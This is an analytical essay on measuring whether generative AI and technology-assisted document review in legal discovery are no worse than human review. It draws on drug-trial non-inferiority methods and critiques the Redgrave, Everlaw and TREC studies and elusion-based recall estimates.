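The same caution applies to the older studies that Roitblat and colleagues cited to show that their reviewers' agreement was realistic. In the 2008 Legal Track, new assessors agreed with earlier ones on 71.3% of documents, close to the 70% to 76% in the Verizon study. But the organisers had chosen equal numbers of relevant and non-relevant documents for this check, so a program that marked no documents relevant would have scored 50%. The new assessors confirmed 58% of the documents previously judged relevant and reversed 18% of those judged non-relevant. If they had performed the same way on a collection with as few responsive documents as Verizon's, their agreement would have been about 80%, higher than in the Verizon study.

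### Careless measurement favours the newcomer

Errors in measurement or treatment tend to shrink the difference between the two groups in a drug trial. In a trial meant to show that a drug is better than a placebo, this usually makes a good drug look ineffective, but in a non-inferiority trial it can make an inferior drug look acceptable. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, a 2020 article, reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

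In document review, a faulty reference standard can do similar damage. Take the earlier example of a standard with 100 truly responsive documents and 198 mistakes. People find 80 of the 100 and the machine finds 60. Each also marks 5% of the non-responsive documents, in a pattern unrelated to the assessor's mistakes. Measured against the faulty standard, recall is about 30% for people and 23% for the machine, so the machine's true shortfall of 20 points appears as less than 7. In a collection large enough to give a narrow interval, the machine would pass a test with a 10-point margin.

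Even a well-run trial depends on the old drug having worked, because two drugs with no effect would look alike. Regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". *Through the looking glass*, a 2011 article on non-inferiority, points out that a trial with only two active treatments has no internal check on this ability. Adding a placebo group, where ethical, provides one.

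A review study could include a deliberately weak third method, such as a crude keyword search or a program that marks nothing. If the weak method scores at least as well as the human reviewers on the chosen measure, a tie between people and machine on that measure means little. Simple agreement would have failed this check on the Verizon data, because a program that marks nothing had the highest agreement score.

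### Choosing the margin

The FDA distinguishes two margins. The wider one, M1, is the whole benefit of the old drug over a placebo, estimated conservatively from past trials. Ruling out a loss as large as M1 shows only that the new drug has some effect. The narrower one, M2, is the largest loss of benefit that would be clinically acceptable. M2 rests on judgment and varies widely. The FDA notes that cardiovascular trials commonly allow a loss of up to half the old drug's benefit, while antibiotic trials, where the benefit over no treatment is large, commonly allow 10 to 15 percentage points.

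The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, released for consultation in November 2025, strongly discourages margins that researchers set or change after seeing the results. It also warns against treating a margin as clinically justified just because it preserves a fraction of the old drug's benefit. That warning applies to document review too. Suppose a keyword search finds 20% of the responsive documents, as in Blair and Maron's experiment, and manual review finds 60%. A margin that preserved half of the improvement would accept a machine that finds 40%. The machine would beat the search, but it would miss 60% of the responsive documents, compared with 40% for manual review, and the calculation doesn't show that the other side should accept the additional misses.

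A margin in percentage points can also be more generous than it looks. In Keeling and colleagues' Project A, which had an estimated 3.4 million responsive documents, five points of recall would be 170,000 documents. When the human baseline is low, a fixed number of points is a large proportion of it. On Topic 203, the professional assessors found only 25% of the responsive documents, so a machine that found 15% would pass with a 10-point margin. Requiring a ratio, such as at least 90% of the reviewers' recall, would avoid this. The FDA's guidance discusses the same choice between differences and ratios, and treats it as depending on evidence about which measure stays stable from study to study.

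Regulators differ on whether a drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows some flexibility if the drug has fewer serious side effects or another advantage over existing treatments. The EMA draft rejects widening the margin at the planning stage for advantages that are only assumed. Instead, researchers first compare the loss of effectiveness with the usual margin, and regulators then weigh that loss against any benefits the trial has demonstrated.

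The European approach seems better suited to discovery. The main advantage of software is lower cost, which mostly benefits the producing party, while the requesting party bears the loss of missed documents. By contrast, a patient who accepts a slightly weaker drug also gets the milder side effects. If the producing party could widen the margin because the software was cheap, it would save money while the requesting party lost more evidence.

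For the same reason, neither the producing party nor its vendor should choose the margin alone. The requesting party has the opposite incentive and would prefer a margin close to zero. The most defensible margin would be one that the parties agreed on, or that a judge set if they could not agree, before anyone had seen the scores. The EMA recommends consulting outside experts or patient representatives on what loss is acceptable, and the requesting party is the nearest equivalent to the patient here.

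The discovery rules suggest some grounds for the decision. Under the rules in force in 2011, as Grossman and Cormack quote them, courts had to weigh the burden of discovery against its likely benefit, given the needs of the case, the amount in dispute, the parties' resources and the importance of the issues. A court could reasonably demand a tighter margin where a few internal emails might prove fraud than in a modest contract dispute. In an earlier guideline, the EMA cautioned that no single rule could cover every clinical situation, and the same is probably true of lawsuits.

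Sometimes the right margin will require more documents than anyone can feasibly read. The EMA draft says researchers in that position should admit that they cannot show non-inferiority, rather than adopt whatever margin their sample can meet. A producing party could still argue on other grounds that its inquiry was reasonable, but it couldn't claim to have shown that its software was no worse than people.

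### Drift from one comparator to the next

A non-inferiority margin allows a new treatment to be slightly worse than its comparator. If that treatment becomes the comparator for the next one, the losses can add up. Researchers call this biocreep, and Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, trace concerns about biocreep and margins back to at least 2003.

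Suppose manual review has 80% recall, the margin is 5 points, and each new system is truly 4 points worse than the one before. The first system has 76% recall, the second 72%, the third 68% and the fourth 64%. Every system is within 5 points of its comparator, but the fourth is 16 points below manual review.

A test on about 1,180 responsive documents would stop most systems that are truly 4 points worse, since each would have only about an 8% chance of passing. But if vendors tested ten of them, there would be a better than even chance that at least one passed. Larger samples would make these systems more likely to pass. With 100,000 responsive documents, they would almost always pass, because a 4-point loss is within the margin and the test would measure it precisely.

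Gladstone and Vach estimated how well the margins used in practice guard against such losses. They collected 174 drug and treatment trials with stated margins and simulated each one 10,000 times, drawing the new treatment's true effect from an assumed distribution. They then counted how often a treatment that passed was actually worse than its comparator. In their middle scenario, 69% of new treatments were worse before any screening. Among those that passed, the share that were worse averaged 52% across trials, with a median of 56%. The margins screened out some inferior treatments, but in about three-fifths of the trials, a treatment that passed was still more likely to be worse than better.

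These figures depend heavily on the assumed starting share of inferior treatments. When Gladstone and Vach assumed that only half were worse, the average share among those that passed fell to 36%. The simulation also counts any inferiority, however slight. It shows that the method carries a risk of drift, which varies with the treatments people choose to test, but it doesn't show that standards of care have actually declined.

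Document review could develop the same kind of chain. If courts accepted TAR because it matched manual review, and vendors then defended a language model because it matched TAR, the model's link to human performance would be indirect. Performance need not decline along the chain, since a model that came close to H5 or Waterloo would still be well ahead of the 2009 assessors on average F1. But a model that only matched a typical 2009 team would have that team's lower recall.

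*A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on migraine drugs, proposes basing each new margin partly on the original comparator's placebo-controlled trials, rather than only on the latest head-to-head result. In document review, the equivalent would be comparing every new system with the same carefully measured human review. That works only if human performance is fairly stable, which the FDA calls the constancy assumption. The 2009 assessors' recall varied so much between topics that a human score from one case seems a poor benchmark for the next. Measuring a new human baseline in each case would solve this, but it would require the large samples described above. A fixed minimum recall would also stop the drift, but someone would have to decide how much recall is enough.

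## How the choice of human changes the result

To show that software is no worse than people, an evaluator has to choose which people to measure and who will grade them, and those choices can reverse the result. In June 2026, a group of lawyers reported that a generative AI tool found 88% of the responsive documents in a collection, while a human team found 64%. In October, two researchers reanalysed the same data and concluded that the two methods were about equally good.

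### The Redgrave study

The lawyers work at Redgrave LLP, which specialises in e-discovery and related areas of law. Robert Keeling, the lead author of their working paper, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, also led the 2020 defence of attorney review. The lawyers took 45,004 documents from a public archive on the American opioid litigation and set a demanding test of responsiveness. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a document had to contain evidence that someone had complied with federal requirements, violated them or recklessly disregarded them, and that just mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

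In one workflow, a lawyer wrote instructions for Relativity aiR for Review, a generative AI tool, which then labelled every document. This took about 18 hours of attorney time. In the other, 24 first-level reviewers read documents in an order set by Relativity's older active-learning software, which took about 1,123 hours. They stopped after 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. The reviewers worked for Cimplifi and did not know they were part of a study, according to the company's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026).

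A subject-matter expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the tool's output and marked 73 as responsive. The table shows how both workflows scored against his decisions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The document counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Marked responsive | Found of the expert's 73 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
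| Generative tool | 224 | 64 | 87.7% (77.9–94.2) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0) |
| Managed review | 120 | 47 | 64.4% (52.3–75.3) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4) |

Several of the parties stood to gain if the tool did well. Redgrave's lawyers use generative review tools in their client work. Relativity sells both of the products compared, and it promotes the study as independent in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*. Cimplifi describes itself as a neutral participant, but it sells managed review that runs on Relativity's generative tools, as it advertises in *AI-Powered Review*. These interests don't show that the results are wrong, and Redgrave gave its data to outside researchers who were likely to be critical.

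### Comparing like with like

Cormack and Grossman's main objection, in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026), is that the two workflows had different rules for what counted as found. In the managed review, which they call filtered, a document counted only if the software ranked it high enough for someone to read it and a first-level reviewer then marked it responsive. In the other workflow, which they call unfiltered, the tool's label was final.

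The reviewers had later coded the remaining 10,595 documents, so every document in the collection had a human decision. This let Cormack and Grossman apply the same rule to both workflows.

The reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted. Any process in which they made the final decision could therefore reach a recall of only about 66%, however good its software. The managed review reached 64.4%, one sampled document short of that maximum.

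Next, they filtered both workflows, counting a document from the generative tool only if a first-level reviewer had also marked it responsive. The tool's recall fell from 88% to 59.5%, slightly below the managed review's. They then removed the filter from both and counted every document that the active-learning software had sent to the reviewers, whatever the reviewers decided.

| Rule for what counts as found | Recall: generative tool | Recall: active learning |
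|---|---|---|
| Redgrave's comparison (only active learning filtered) | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Both filtered by first-level reviewers | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| Neither filtered | 87.7% | 97.2% |

In the managed review, the active-learning software brought 71 of the expert's 73 documents to the reviewers, who rejected 24 of them. Most of the gap that Redgrave reported was therefore a disagreement between the expert and the first-level reviewers, and it provides little evidence about the older software.

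The unfiltered comparison also has a weakness. To reach 97.2% recall, the active-learning workflow would have to hand over all 34,409 documents its reviewers read, only about 9% of which would be responsive by the expert's standard. A random 76% of the collection would, on average, contain 76% of the responsive documents. The generative tool marked only 22% of the sample. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that unfiltered review with this software would probably be considered disproportionate because of its cost.

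A method called S-CAL gives Cormack and Grossman better evidence for their conclusion. They trained it on first-level reviewers' decisions about 2,000 documents, then let it classify the collection without a human filter. It roughly matched the generative tool at both of the tool's usable settings. However, people still have to read the 2,000 documents, which would take roughly 50 to 65 hours at the managed team's pace, compared with 18 hours of attorney time for the generative tool. The generative tool also costs money to run, but Relativity declined to tell them what it charges for heavy use.

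Cormack and Grossman also have a professional interest, because they developed S-CAL and the version of continuous active learning that did best in the filtered comparison. Their versions derive from open-source code, so outsiders can check them more easily than the generative tool, whose instructions Redgrave has kept confidential. As of early October 2026, Redgrave does not appear to have published a reply to the reanalysis.

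Their verdict that the methods are "comparable" should also be treated cautiously, because they base it on differences within the sampling error and set no non-inferiority margin. Under the assumptions used earlier to calculate sample sizes, a test with only 73 responsive documents could support a margin no tighter than about 20 points. The reanalysis undermines the claim that the generative tool is better than the older software, but it doesn't establish that the two are equivalent.

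One of Redgrave's findings still holds. By the expert's standard, the tool working alone found more responsive documents than this managed review did, in far fewer hours. A client choosing between the two complete processes would want to know that, but would also need to know that the tool marked nearly twice as many documents as the review did, and that the expert judged about 70% of the documents the tool marked to be not responsive.

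Keeling presents the extra documents as material that humans could review. But the filtered result suggests that if reviewers like Cimplifi's reviewed them to remove false alarms, the tool's high recall would drop to about 60%.

Keeling attributes the low precision partly to the small share of responsive documents, 7.3% of the sample. Cormack and Grossman reply that they know of no evidence for this, and that TAR did much better in the 2009 Legal Track on topics where only 0.3% to 1.5% of documents were responsive. Keeling's argument is arithmetically sound, because a given false-alarm rate lowers precision more when a larger share of the documents is non-responsive. The 2009 figures are also a poor comparison, because human readers filtered Waterloo's results but not the generative tool's.

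### Four kinds of human baseline

In a study like this, a person can be the comparator, whose performance the software has to match, or the grader, whose decisions count as correct. Redgrave used first-level reviewers as the comparator and the expert as the grader. If the roles were reversed, the expert would have a recall of 39% and a precision of 64%, and would appear to have missed most of the responsive documents.

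At least four kinds of human judgment could fill either role:

- **First-level reviewers.** They represent the practice that software usually replaces, and Cormack and Grossman note that the legal industry widely accepts their decisions as a reasonable basis for production.
- **A single expert.** An expert's judgment is probably closer to that of the lawyer responsible for the case, but it is still one person's reading of the request.
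- **A consensus.** Several people read the same documents, and someone resolves their disagreements. This removes some individual mistakes, though not the ones that everybody makes.
- **The same expert on another day.** This measures how consistent the grader is, and so how high a score against that grader could reasonably go.

Overlap figures show how much these judgments can differ. Cormack and Grossman calculated them for the Redgrave data and collected others from earlier research. The last column converts each overlap to the F1 score that one set of judgments would get if graded against the other, using F1 = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap).

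| Judgments compared | Overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon's original attorneys and the two later teams | 16% | 27–28% |
| Pairs of retired analysts | 30–35% | 46–52% |
| Redgrave's expert and the first-level reviewers | 32% | 49% |
| Redgrave's expert and the generative tool, broad setting | 28% | 43% |
| Redgrave's expert and S-CAL | 36% | 53% |
| Redgrave's expert and the generative tool, strict setting | 42% | 59% |
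| One state archivist at two different times | 60–81% | 75–89% |

The archivist agreed with himself far more than different professionals agreed with one another, but his F1 against his own earlier decisions could still be as low as 75%. A system that scored 75% against a grader like him might already agree with him as closely as he agreed with himself. But the archivist was sorting public records, so his figures may not apply to an expert reading opioid documents.

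The table also shows that an evaluator could truthfully report that the same tool agreed with the expert more than the first-level reviewers did, or less, depending on the setting. The broad setting, which includes documents labelled as marginal, produced the 88% recall in Redgrave's headline but overlapped with the expert less than the reviewers did. The strict setting, which leaves those documents out, had the highest overlap of any method. However, the sample is small. A rough 95% interval around the reviewers' 32% is 25% to 40%, so S-CAL's 36% is not firm evidence that it was closer to the expert than the people who trained it.

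The same review can score differently depending on who grades it. In Neil Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the managed team's own quality check sampled the documents set aside and reported 100% recall, while the expert's random sample put recall at 64%. Cameron explains that a standard check of this kind cannot detect responsive documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. It relies on the first-level reviewers' decisions for everything they read, so it mainly tests whether the software left responsive documents unread. The 100% figure was close to the truth on that narrower question, since the software had missed only two of the 73 responsive documents the expert identified.

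The term "first-level reviewers" is also loose, because it doesn't specify how closely the reviewers were supervised. Cimplifi writes that its part in the study was a baseline, and that in real engagements it adds quality control and expert oversight. It has a commercial reason to say so, but a senior lawyer who checked the reviewers' early decisions might well have corrected a misunderstanding that affected many documents. The study doesn't show how a managed review supervised this way would have compared.

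### The expert's second look

After his blind review, the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had marked non-responsive and the generative tool had marked responsive. This time he could read the tool's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed ten decisions to responsive and, according to Cameron, moved another six to "borderline".

If the ten changes were right, the sample contained at least 83 responsive documents and the expert had found 88% of them on his first reading. The tool's recall would be 89%, slightly better than the expert's. The managed team's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had also marked.

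But the procedure could only help the tool. The expert reconsidered documents that the tool had flagged and he had rejected, so each one he changed to responsive turned an apparent mistake by the tool into a success. He did not recheck documents that he had accepted and the tool had rejected, where he might have withdrawn a decision after seeing the tool's reasoning. He also did not recheck documents that both had rejected, where both might have been wrong.

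Keeling sees the ten changes as evidence that the tool can help an expert catch mistakes, and notes that the expert kept his original decision in most cases. Cameron objects that no second expert checked the changes, so the study can't show whether the tool corrected the expert or merely persuaded him. He suggests testing disagreements in both directions, with an independent expert who can overrule the first. It would also help to have the first expert re-read some documents without the tool's reasons, because he might have changed a few of the ten decisions anyway.

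### The 1,600-document case study

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, another 2026 Redgrave study, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, used a different design. It tested the same Relativity tool on 1,600 documents from a closed case in which a client had answered a regulator's subpoena. All four authors are Redgrave lawyers. An advance excerpt reported 89% recall and 85% precision. The final article, published in the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy*'s *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), reports 83.9% and 84.7%.

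The authors adapted the tool's instructions from the original attorneys' protocol and refined them on two batches of 50 documents. Two attorneys who had led the original review resolved disagreements between the tool and the earlier coding. They sided with the tool on five of six disagreements in the first batch and four of ten in the second. When the attorneys overruled the tool, the authors considered whether to revise its instructions. The same two attorneys then graded the 1,600 documents and found 559 responsive.

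The tool marked 554 documents as responsive, and the graders agreed on 469. It labelled another 368 as borderline, of which 69 were responsive. Counting the borderline documents as responsive would raise recall to 96.2% and lower precision to 58.4%.

This design can show how closely a tool, after some adjustment, reproduces the judgment of the people who ran a review, which is useful to a legal team that wants more documents coded the same way. The tool in this study had no access to a document's date or the email it was attached to, and it did so badly on a set of specialised working papers that the authors abandoned that test. They understood the tool to be running on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so newer models might do better.

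However, the results do not show that the tool was no worse than the original attorneys. The authors write that it identified responsive documents "on par with attorney reviewers" and raised fewer false alarms, but they give no recall or precision for those attorneys. They could have calculated both, since they had the attorneys' original decisions and the graders' decisions on all 1,600 documents. Instead they compare the tool's recall with an absolute threshold, the 70% to 75% that they say people widely accept for TAR.

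The graders were not independent either. They had led the original review, and their explanations had helped shape the tool's instructions. They were told not to defer to the tool or to the earlier coding, but hiding both would have been a stronger safeguard. A high score could partly mean that the tool had learned the graders' own interpretation of the subpoena, which someone else might not have shared.

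The precision figure is also hard to apply to other collections, because 35% of the sample was responsive. If the tool kept the same recall and false-alarm rate in a collection where 7.3% of documents were responsive, as in the opioid sample, its precision would fall from 85% to about 45%. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies' precision figures.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, several of whom work for Relativity, describe a better design in an article on validation in the same issue of the journal. In their worked example, the graders are senior attorneys who took no part in the review and do not know how anyone classified the documents. Graders like these could have scored the original attorneys and the tool side by side. The study should also have had both graders read at least some of the same documents. Redgrave's two graders split the 1,600 documents between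 them with no overlap, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed.

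## Whether parity hid weak absolute performance

Comparing software with people shows which does better, but not whether either does well. Grossman and Cormack report that the human assessors in the 2009 Legal Track data missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents, depending on the topic. Software that only matched the weakest of those reviews would miss three of every four relevant documents, yet its user could truthfully call it no worse than human. The objection to the standard is that matching a poor baseline made poor results look respectable. Oard and Webber seem to have seen this risk, since they list measuring absolute as well as relative effectiveness among the main challenges of e-discovery.

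### A range that almost any tool can meet

At least one vendor still uses what appear to be the 2009 scores as a benchmark. In *GenAI Document Review Surpasses Human Performance on Real World Litigation Data*, Pasternak describes how the software company Everlaw tested its own generative AI tool on 7,737 documents from four active lawsuits. The tool had a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.67, which Pasternak calls "well in the range" of human reviewers. She puts human recall at 0.25 to 0.8 and human precision at 0.05 to 0.89. She names no source for these figures, but they match the lowest and highest human scores in the 2011 study.

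A tool that found only a quarter of the responsive documents, and was wrong about 19 of every 20 documents it marked as responsive, would still fall within that range. No group of assessors in 2009 did that badly on both measures at once.

Everlaw's tool did far better than the bottom of the range, and its recall was above the top. But the test mostly scored the tool against the decisions of first-pass reviewers, so a recall of 0.89 means that it marked 89% of the documents those reviewers had marked. In the one data set where a second-pass review allowed a direct comparison, the tool's recall was 0.82 and the first-pass reviewers' was 0.6. (Pasternak reports this as a 36% improvement, which is the relative increase. The difference is 22 percentage points.) If the reviewers in the other three lawsuits also missed two-fifths of the responsive documents, the 0.89 figure is a poor guide to how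 much of the evidence the tool would find.

### What searchers believed they had found

In Blair and Maron's 1985 experiment, searchers found about 20% of the relevant documents but believed they had found 75%. The experiment is the best-known evidence that searchers can't tell how well they have done. According to Grossman and Cormack, the searchers were skilled paralegals who, for each of 51 requests, read the results of their keyword searches and revised the searches until they were satisfied. Their average precision was 79%.

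The high precision may explain their confidence. About four of every five documents they retrieved were relevant, so what they saw suggested that the searches were working. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) warn that people often mistake high precision for high recall. They also cite a 2009 experiment by Maureen Dostert and Diane Kelly in which most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but the average was 7%.

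Blair and Maron's 20% is an estimate of recall for keyword searching, not for people reading every document. But manual reviewers have a similar problem assessing their own work. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a document gets no sign of the mistake, so the legal profession's long satisfaction with manual review does little to support premise 1.

Blair and Maron thought the searchers could not have done better even if they had known how much they were missing. Gerard Salton, another information retrieval researcher, thought they could have raised recall by broadening their queries or using the system's relevance ranking, with some loss of precision. If Salton was right, the searchers stopped at 20% recall partly because they didn't know it was that low. Keyword searches in the Legal Track also missed most of the relevant documents in 2007 and 2008, when their average recall was 22% and 24%,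 though it was 57% in 2006.

### How far disagreement excuses a low score

One defence of the human baseline relies on Voorhees's practical limit of about 65% precision at 65% recall. On this view, a reviewer who scores 65% may be doing the job about as well as anyone can.

The limit can explain a score of 65%, but most of the human scores from 2009 were much lower. The assessors' F1 scores on the five topics were 9.5%, 40.0%, 16.7%, 30.2% and 83.7%. Low precision accounts for much of the shortfall, but two of the five recall scores, 25% and 37%, were also far below 65%.

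On the same five topics, the software teams, H5 and Waterloo, exceeded Voorhees's limit, with neither recall nor precision falling below 67%. Her figure describes people who judge documents separately, so it is not a fixed ceiling. The teams in 2009 could question the senior lawyer who had the final say. First-level reviewers in a real case usually work from instructions written by the lawyers in charge, which should also let them agree with those lawyers more often than strangers would.

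Disagreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer, either. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) describes a game in which eleven volunteers, mostly well-known e-discovery lawyers and judges, looked at 25 T-shaped figures and had to pick out those that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. They gave nine different answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, although the height and width of every figure differed by more than 5%. Grossman and Cormack accept that judging a T is not like judging a document. The game shows only that agreement rates can't separate mistakes from differences of opinion, and that someone has to look at the documents to do that.

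### What kinds of documents went missing

A related defence is that the missed documents may have been borderline, so missing them would matter less. This can be tested against the 211 missed documents that Grossman and Cormack sorted in 2011. Of these, 160 were about destroying or retaining documents (Topic 204), and 51 were about football and gambling (Topic 207).

| Type of miss | Example | Documents | Share |
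|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | An email saying "I'll be shredding" until 11am | 137 | 65% |
| Misreading of the guidelines | An automatic warning that a mailbox is nearly full | 67 | 31% |
| Debatable | An email about where to store original guarantees | 7 | 4% |

(The shares are the published ones. The counts give 32% and 3% for the last two rows.)

On these figures, a careful reader with the guidelines would have caught nearly all of the missed documents, which weakens the defence. The assessors' low recall on Topic 204 was therefore mostly a real failure, and harsh grading explains little of it.

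However, the two authors did the sorting themselves, and they disclosed in their 2012 follow-up that Grossman had been the topic authority for Topic 204. Grossman had therefore already ruled that the reviewer was wrong on about three-quarters of the 211 documents before helping to decide whether the reviewer had made an error. The authors acknowledged in 2012 that neither was at arm's length from the 2009 exercise. They published the documents and invited other researchers to check their work.

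The follow-up covered all seven topics and took up to 50 overturned decisions of each kind from each topic. Grossman and Cormack say they had expected mostly ambiguous documents. Among the documents that assessors had missed, they judged the topic authority clearly right on 88%, clearly wrong on 4%, and arguable on 8%. On football and gambling, the authority was clearly right on only 73%. The 2012 sample included documents that other teams had appealed, which may explain why this figure is so far below the 2011 one. The original figure of 4% debatable now looks too low, but even on the later figures nearly nine in ten misses were errors.

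They also tested Grossman's consistency. Cormack sorted 100 of the overturned Topic 204 decisions and doubted ten. Grossman then judged those ten again without seeing any earlier decision. She repeated her ruling on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. All three reversals concerned documents she had originally ruled non-responsive. She confirmed four of the five she had originally ruled responsive, the kind that counts as a miss. The evidence for reviewer error on Topic 204 therefore holds up fairly well, though it would be stronger if she had also rechecked some of the 90 that Cormack accepted.

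In 2012, Grossman and Cormack concluded that the vast majority of disagreements came from human error. Their 2020 chapter is hard to reconcile with this. There they write that two equally competent teams will confirm no more than about 70% of each other's responsive documents because relevance is subjective, and that neither team's work is necessarily defective. Both claims can be true only if they describe different reviews. Two teams with no shared guidelines might reasonably disagree about whether a mailbox warning concerns the deletion of documents, but once a senior lawyer has written down that it does, a reviewer who rejects it has made a mistake. If so, the 70% limit does little to excuse weak performance by a supervised team with written instructions.

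The sorting also does not show whether the missed documents mattered. One of the plain errors involved an email asking a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues. The email was clearly responsive to a request about football and gambling but would be unlikely to decide many lawsuits. Grossman and Cormack estimate that perhaps 70% or more of the responsive documents in a typical case resemble one another and may be only marginally important, while some of the others may be very important.

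### What proportionality can justify

The law requires a reasonable and proportionate search, so low recall isn't automatically a breach. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives a practical reason for this. When software ranks the documents most likely to be responsive first, responsive documents become sparser as the review goes on, so each extra point of recall requires reading more documents than the last. Stopping at 80% recall may be sensible if reaching 85% would mean reading another 100,000 documents.

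To make that argument, a lawyer needs some idea of what the review has missed and what it would cost to find more. Suppose two reviews each have 60% recall, and reaching 75% would mean reading 5,000 more documents in the first and 300,000 more in the second. Stopping is much easier to defend in the second case, but if a human team would have scored 60% in both, comparing the reviews with human performance doesn't help a court tell them apart.

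### The elusion trap

Lawyers can estimate a review's recall by sampling, without comparing the review to another one. A common shortcut is to sample only the discarded documents and report elusion, the share of them that are responsive.

Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are responsive. The software discards 950,000, and 0.4% of these are responsive. That sounds excellent, but the discard pile is very large:

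Missed documents = 0.004 × 950,000 = 3,800

Recall = (10,000 − 3,800) / 10,000 = 62%

Elusion estimates also have wide margins of error. If a lawyer samples 1,600 discarded documents and finds six responsive ones, the 95% interval for elusion runs from about 0.14% to 0.82%. The review could have missed between 1,300 and 7,800 responsive documents, and its recall could be from 44% to 83%. Grossman and Cormack calculate that even if the sample contained no responsive documents, elusion could be as high as 0.23%. At that rate, the review would have missed about 2,200 responsive documents, and its recall would be 74%.

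Many lawyers sample about 2,400 documents because they believe this gives a 2% margin of error. Grossman and Cormack explain that the margin is 2% of the whole collection, which here is 20,000 documents, or twice the number that are responsive. A random sample of 2,400 would contain only about 24 responsive documents, and a recall estimate based on those 24 would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way.

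The contents of the discard pile can matter as much as the percentage. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 Illinois case in which one side ran an additional search term over the discarded documents and the results cast doubt on the elusion test.

### Losses before the review begins

Elusion has another blind spot when lawyers run a keyword filter first and then sample only what the later review discarded. If the keywords catch 75% of the responsive documents and the review finds 75% of those, the result is:

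End-to-end recall = 0.75 × 0.75 = 56%

The loss is greater with three stages (keywords, software and human reviewers). Grossman and Cormack calculate that three stages with 70% recall each would find only 34% of the responsive documents, and three with 85% each would find 61%. They multiply the recall rates, which assumes that documents that survive one stage are no easier to find at the next. If documents that contain the keywords are also easier for reviewers to recognise, the true figures will be somewhat higher.

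A comparison with people can hide the most when reviewers and software start from the same filtered collection, because the measurement leaves out the responsive documents that the filter removed. If the filter keeps about 75% of the responsive documents and reviewers and software each find 75% of those, someone could truthfully report that the software was no worse, even though the requesting party would receive only about 56% of the responsive documents either way.

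Grossman and Cormack think a federal court made this mistake in 2013, in litigation over Biomet hip implants. The court concluded that the process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents". But they say the keyword filter alone had an estimated recall of about 60%, so the recall of the whole process must have been substantially lower.

### Blind re-review

Grossman and Cormack propose a better method. The producing party draws random samples from the documents it produced and from those it left out for any reason. An independent reviewer assesses the mixed samples without knowing which group each document came from or how anyone coded it. The party then scales up the reviewer's decisions to the size of each group.

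In the example above, suppose that people read the 50,000 documents that the software kept and produced 6,000 of them. With the sample sizes that Grossman and Cormack suggest, the results might look like this:

| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 6,000 | 400 | 310 | 4,650 |
| Read and rejected | 44,000 | 400 | 14 | 1,540 |
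| Discarded by software | 950,000 | 1,600 | 6 | 3,563 |

The estimated recall is 4,650 out of 9,753, or 48%. A report on the software alone would have put recall at 63%, because it would have counted as found the 1,540 documents that the reviewers read and wrongly rejected. The 48% estimate is rough, since the uncertainty in the last row alone allows a recall anywhere from 33% to 62%. Even so, this review probably missed about half of the responsive documents, which would not be apparent from an elusion of 0.4%.

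An independent reviewer is essential to measuring recall. Lawyers often treat 70% recall as a pass mark, but Grossman and Cormack call the number meaningless unless people know how it was measured. Suppose a party took its own reviewers' decisions as correct and withheld 30% of the documents they had marked responsive. Its measured recall would be 70%. Measured against an independent reviewer, who would agree with the party's reviewers about 70% of the time at best, its recall would be no more than 49%.

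### Stopping at the right time

In continuous active learning, lawyers also have to decide when to stop, and using a sample to decide can bias the result. Lewis, who worked for a review-software company, and colleagues analyse a common method. Before the review, experts find a random set of responsive documents. The team then stops once its reviewers have come across, say, 80% of that set.

With ten documents in the set, the team would stop on finding the eighth. Sometimes the team finds the eighth early by luck and stops too soon. By Lewis and colleagues' reasoning, average recall at that point is only 8/11, or 73%. The chance that true recall is below the 80% target is about 68%.

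Their solution is to require a team to find more of the set before stopping. The table shows how many documents the team would have to find to be 95% confident of at least 80% recall.

| Responsive documents in the set | Number to find before stopping | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

With fewer than 14 documents in the set, the method can't give this assurance. A larger set takes more work to build, but it often saves work overall because the team can stop sooner. In one test, the longest of 100 simulated reviews took 14 times as much work with a set of 14 as with a set of 30.

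Repeated elusion tests are biased for a similar reason. Some teams sample the discarded documents, continue the review if they find a responsive one, and test again. If true elusion is 0.2%, a sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing no responsive documents and so passing. If further review found almost nothing new, a team that tested up to three times would have about a 75% chance of passing.

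Lewis and colleagues' guarantee is limited because they count a document as found once a reviewer has opened it. If reviewers recognise only 75% of the responsive documents they read, a review with a certified recall of 80% would produce only 60% of all responsive documents. In the Redgrave study, the managed team's own quality check reported 100% recall for much the same reason.

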